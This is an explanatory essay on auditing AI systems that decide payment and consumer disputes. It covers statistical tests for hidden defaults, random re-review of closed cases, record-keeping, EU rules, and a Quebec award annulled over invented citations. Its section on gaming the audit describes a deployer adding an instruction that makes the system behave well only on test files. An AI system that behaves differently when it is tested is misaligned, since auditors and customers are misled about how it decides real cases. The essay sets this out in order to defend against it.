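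An answer such as "cannot determine" should count as a refusal.

The label test works better on the builder's claim for delay than on card payments, where the law treats banks and customers differently. In one version, a large company is the builder, and a sole trader owns the site and holds the access log. In the other, they swap roles, and the log, dates and sums stay the same. If the company wins more often than the sole trader in both roles, its name or size is affecting the result.

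Reversing the burden separates the written rule from whatever default the model brings with it. An auditor who runs 400 empty files under both instructions might get these results:

| Under "refund unless" | Under "refuse unless" | Files | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Refusal | 300 | The instruction decides |
| Refusal | Refusal | 80 | A built-in default for the bank |
| Refund | Refund | 15 | A built-in default for the customer |
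| Refusal | Refund | 5 | Random variation, or a misread instruction |

A bank that had written "refund unless" would be refusing 85 of the 400 customers, or 21%, against its own rule.

The auditor should send the files through the whole deployed system, because a default can also come from ordinary code. Yang and colleagues had pairs of AI judges debate which of two answers was better. When their software couldn't read a judge's verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A in the first round and kept the judge's previous verdict in later rounds. Accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points between the first round and the last. But the software didn't save the raw replies or record which ones it had failed to read, so nobody could tell how much of the gain came from the debate. In a dispute system, a similar fallback could turn every unreadable answer into a refusal.

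### What 400 empty files can show

If the system grants a refund in 200 of 400 empty files, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 percentage points. The true rate is then probably between 45% and 55%, so the system has no consistent default. Running every file a second time helps explain why. If the same customers win again, something in their files is deciding the outcome, perhaps the amount or the tone. If many results change, the decision is closer to a coin toss.

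This margin assumes 400 different files. Writing 40 files and running each ten times gives much less information, because a model tends to repeat itself. Yang and colleagues measured how much repeated verdicts from the same model shared their errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical), and found values between 0.66 and 0.97 on one set of comparisons. At 0.7, those 400 runs give only about as much information as 55 separate files, and the margin grows to 13 points.

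An auditor can compare two versions of a case more precisely by using the same files for both. Suppose the system decides 400 files in each version and grants 200 refunds when the bank doesn't reply but 176 when the bank cites privacy law, a fall from 50% to 44%. If the auditor had used different files for the two versions, the margin of error on that 6-point difference would be about 7 points, and the fall could easily be chance. With the same files, the auditor can ignore every file whose outcome stayed the same. If 32 files changed from refund to refusal and 8 changed the other way, the margin is only 3 points. If the bank's reason had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 8 would occur about once in 5,500 tries.

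Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test. An auditor who runs many such tests will find some differences by chance, so has to set a stricter threshold for significance. When Yang and colleagues used a stricter threshold for 18 comparisons between AI judges, only two remained significant.

Even if all 400 files come out as the rule requires, the true failure rate could be about 0.75%, or 150 cases a year for a deployer that handles 20,000 claims a year. The result also holds only for the version tested, so the auditor has to repeat the tests whenever the deployer changes the model, the instructions or the input form.

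### Why win rates and appeals mislead

The easiest figure for a deployer to publish is how often customers win, but an auditor can learn almost nothing about accuracy from it. If 500 of 1,000 claims are true, a system that grants 500 refunds could have decided every claim correctly or every claim incorrectly.

Reversals on appeal don't show how many decisions were wrong. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 refunds, 300 customers appeal, and 180 of them win. The bank can report that 1.8% of its refusals were overturned, while a consumer group can report that 60% of appeals succeeded. Both figures are correct, but the number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 180 to 9,880, because nobody checked the 9,700 that weren't appealed.

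People who appeal tend to have more money at stake, more time and better documents than those who don't. A customer who lost because she had no documents has little reason to try again, so appeals are especially likely to miss the errors that a bad default causes. They also miss nearly all wrong refunds, since customers don't appeal those and the bank seldom challenges its own system.

Differences between reviewers add a further distortion. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) points out that they partly explain how often reviewers send decisions back at the US Social Security Administration, which decides disability claims and is the country's largest adjudication system. Delay also removes people from the appeals process. Between 2008 and 2019 most claimants waited more than a year for their appeal, and nearly 110,000 died before a final decision.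 Reviewers who see only the same thin file will often repeat the error, as Michigan's staff did.

### The Canadian award

Courts can detect some misuse of AI in a single decision. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), set aside an arbitral award over its AI-generated reasoning. The arbitrator had dismissed a Montreal care home's claim for about C$1.2 million in back pay from a public health authority because the claim missed a contractual deadline. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment on that ground.

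The health authority argued that without an expert witness, the court shouldn't conclude that the arbitrator had used AI or that his sources didn't exist. Judge Martin Sheehan answered that the ordinary civil standard applied, and that the reference numbers for the court decisions led to unrelated cases. The award also quoted a scholarly article that nobody could find, and cited an earlier arbitral award that Quebec's legal information service confirmed did not exist.

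The invented authorities were the only ones that supported the arbitrator's own reasoning. Sheehan inferred that the arbitrator had probably delegated his authority and failed to check the result. This broke the agreed procedure, because the parties had chosen a particular person to decide. Sheehan said that a smaller use of AI, or one on a less important point, might not justify annulment.

In the same case, the care home had also argued that the deadline itself was unlawful. Sheehan rejected that argument, partly because a court hearing such a challenge can't review the merits, even if the arbitrator misread the law. A misplaced burden of proof would probably count as a mistake on the merits too, which suggests that an award with that mistake would usually survive a challenge.

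A challenge would be even harder if the parties had agreed to let an AI decide. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* concludes that the judgment leaves very little room to annul such an award.

### Deciding a random sample again

A better way to measure errors is to draw closed cases at random and have people decide them again. The reviewers should see the full records, including logs that nobody filed the first time, but not the original outcome. The sample has to include cases that customers abandoned, which count as refusals because the bank kept the money.

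Suppose a bank closed 10,000 disputes last year, and an auditor draws 200 refusals and 200 refunds.

| | Refusals | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Closed cases | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Cases reviewed | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong after full review | 30 (15%) | 10 (5%) |
| Estimated wrong decisions in the year | 600 | 300 |
| Rough 95% range | 400 to 800 | 120 to 480 |

About 6,300 claims were therefore true (600 wrongly refused and 5,700 rightly refunded), so honest customers lost 9.5% of the time. By the same calculation, about 8% of false claims succeeded.

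To judge the default, the auditor has to separate errors caused by missing evidence from errors in reading the evidence. Suppose 75 of the 200 refusals had no log in the original file, and 25 of those 75 were wrong. Scaled up to the year, that is 1,500 refusals without a log, 500 of them wrong. Granting refunds in all 1,500 cases would have corrected the 500 wrong refusals but created 1,000 wrong refunds.

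If both mistakes do equal harm, that exchange does more harm than it prevents. But if a wrong refusal does €1,200 of harm and a wrong refund €400, the exchange prevents €600,000 of harm and causes €400,000. At those harms, refunding is the better default when more than 25% of refusals without a log are wrong. One in three of these refusals was wrong, but with only 75 cases the margin of error is about 11 points, so the true share could be below 25%. The auditor would need about 340 refusals without a log to reduce the margin to 5 points.

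The calculation also probably overstates the number of wrong refunds, because it assumes that the bank would keep withholding logs after doing so began to cost it money. Where the law already puts the burden on the bank, no such calculation can justify the refusals.

Some cases will stay unsettled because the log no longer exists. If the reviewers can't settle another 20 of the 200 refusals, between 15% and 25% were wrong. An auditor who drops those cases and reports 17% hides this uncertainty. Counting them as correct applies a default in the bank's favour.

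Reviewers make mistakes too, so two of them should independently decide the same part of the sample. In one set of technical answers that Yang and colleagues used, agreement between human raters was only 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If reviewers of payment disputes disagree that much, an estimated error rate of 15% may reflect their mistakes more than the system's.

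### What the system has to record

A full review is possible only if the deployer kept the right information when it decided the case.

| Record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Instructions in force, model version, and the code for unreadable answers | To run the case again as the system first decided it |
| Evidence requested, from whom and when | To distinguish a withheld log from one that nobody asked for |
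| Evidence received, in its original form | To check whether the summary left anything out |
| Reason for silence, with any proof of it | To separate deletion, privacy objections and unanswered requests |
| Ground of decision | To count the decisions that depended on missing evidence |

The ground for each decision should come from a fixed list, such as "the bank proved consent" or "the bank did not prove consent". Free text makes these grounds hard to count, and a fluent paragraph can leave it unclear which one applied.

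Structured records helped Social Security find common errors in its decisions. Staff who assisted its appeals body used to write up cases in free-form notes. According to Glaze and colleagues, the agency replaced these with an electronic form built on a decision tree, which covered about 2,000 types of decision. The agency could then see which errors were common in which hearing offices. Nearly all the errors were inadvertent. Adjudicators had adopted shortcuts that usually, but not always, gave the right result. The agency used what it learned to rewrite unclear policies and train staff.

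A model's stated grounds may not match how it decides, so the auditor should also compare the recorded grounds with the results of the constructed tests.

### What the AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act classifies some AI adjudicators as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. The category covers AI that helps courts interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It also covers AI that bodies outside the courts use in a similar way, but *Recital 61* limits this to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. The recital also states that a human must make the final decision.

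The European Commission published draft guidelines on these categories in May 2026. According to Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026), a system that drafts decisions is covered even if a person makes the final one, but a system that only searches the evidence or puts it in date order is not. The draft's examples of dispute bodies include arbitration, ombudsmen and complaints boards, but it describes such a body as impartial.

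A bank's own complaints system is therefore probably outside this category, although the bank gains most from a bad default. A body whose decisions the parties can ignore may also be outside it, because its decisions might have no legal effect.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk duties for this kind of system to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether rewriting the instruction on who must prove what would count as a significant change.

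As adopted in 2024, the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and requires deployers to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months. That minimum is less than half the 13 months an EU customer has to report an unauthorised payment. The duty to record events doesn't clearly cover which evidence the system requested or why a party stayed silent, so a deployer could comply and still leave an auditor without the necessary records.

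Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that seriously affects them. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the deployer owes this explanation even if a human took part in the decision. The article's start date was 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so people probably can't rely on the right before then. A customer could learn from an explanation that she lost because a log was missing, but not how many others lost for the same reason.

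*Clashing Frameworks* (2025) proposes fully or partly exempting commercial arbitration from the Act's high-risk rules, because the rules fit badly with confidentiality and the parties' freedom to choose a procedure. Random review also raises confidentiality concerns, but an auditor can accept the same duty of secrecy as the arbitrator and publish only totals.

### The consumer disputes directive

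The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025) revises the rules for bodies that settle consumer disputes outside the courts. A body that uses automated means in its decision-making must tell the parties in advance. Either party can then ask for a qualified person at the body to review the outcome. This covers decisions on whether to accept a case as well as who wins. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 amending Directive 2013/11/EU on alternative dispute resolution*, member states must adopt national laws by 20 March 2028 and apply them by 20 September 2028.

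The review will help people who ask for it, but the reversal rate will be misleading for the same reasons as other appeal figures. The directive doesn't require random checks, though according to its recitals, national authorities should check dispute bodies when necessary, for example after justified complaints about systematic failings.

The directive also sets a default for when a trader doesn't reply. A trader has 20 working days, or up to 30 in complex or exceptional cases, to tell the dispute body whether it will take part. If it doesn't answer, the body may presume a refusal and close the case without an outcome for the consumer. National law must set the consequences of failing to reply, so a country could add a penalty. The duty to reply doesn't apply where participation is compulsory or where the body can reach an outcome without the trader's consent.

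Under another provision, a dispute body whose decision-makers work for or are paid by a single trader may use only the case data that the trader or the consumer specifically provides. This keeps the body from browsing the trader's other records, but it probably also prevents an AI adjudicator there from fetching a missing log itself.

### How a deployer could game the audit

A deployer that expects auditors to test with empty files can add an instruction to refund whenever a file is empty. The old default would still decide real cases, because their files usually contain a refusal letter and some standard terms. With a regulator's permission, the auditor can avoid being misled by adapting real closed cases and submitting them through the ordinary complaints channel.

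The bank can distort random review in other ways. If it learns which cases the auditor has drawn, it can search harder for logs that help it in those cases. It can also classify awkward cases as withdrawn, or use a form so demanding that many customers give up before their complaint gets a number. Each case should therefore go on the list at the customer's first contact, and the auditor should draw cases without warning after they close.

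To guard against later edits, the deployer can send the auditor a digital fingerprint of each file on the day the case closes. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file's contents, so it changes if anyone alters them. It can't show that the file was complete in the first place.

### What an audit costs

Constructed tests cost much less than full review, which people have to do. Running 400 files in six versions, twice each, takes 4,800 runs, or €480 at €0.10 a run. If each case takes two hours to review at €60 an hour, reviewing 400 cases costs €48,000, or €4.80 for each of the 10,000 disputes.

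An audit costs small deployers far more per case handled, because the required sample shrinks much more slowly than the caseload. To estimate a rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points, an auditor needs to review about 370 cases out of 10,000, but about 170 out of 300. Small deployers that use the same system with the same instructions could share the cost of one review.

Using a second AI model to review the cases would save most of the money, but it might repeat the first model's mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that even panels of different models gained less from voting than they would have if their errors were independent. An AI reviewer could instead help the people deciding the case find relevant pages in a long log.

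### The auditor needs the bank's records too

An auditor who asks the bank for the full log is in much the same position as the customer. The bank may send only the parts it chooses, say the log is gone, or take months to answer.

A regulator should choose the auditor, for the same reason that an outside body should approve the default. The regulator should pay the auditor from a levy on all deployers. The auditor should also compare the bank's logs with outside evidence, such as the shop's delivery address and the alerts on the customer's phone. If the two often conflict, the auditor has reason to doubt the bank's other logs.

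The audit also needs a production burden. When the bank can't supply the log for a sampled refusal, the auditor should publish the full range of possible rates of wrong refusal, but use the highest to decide whether the bank passes. In the earlier example, that means 25% instead of 15%. This is harsh on a bank that lost some logs innocently, so the auditor can make an exception for a proven accident, but not for routine deletion, since the bank knows an audit may come.
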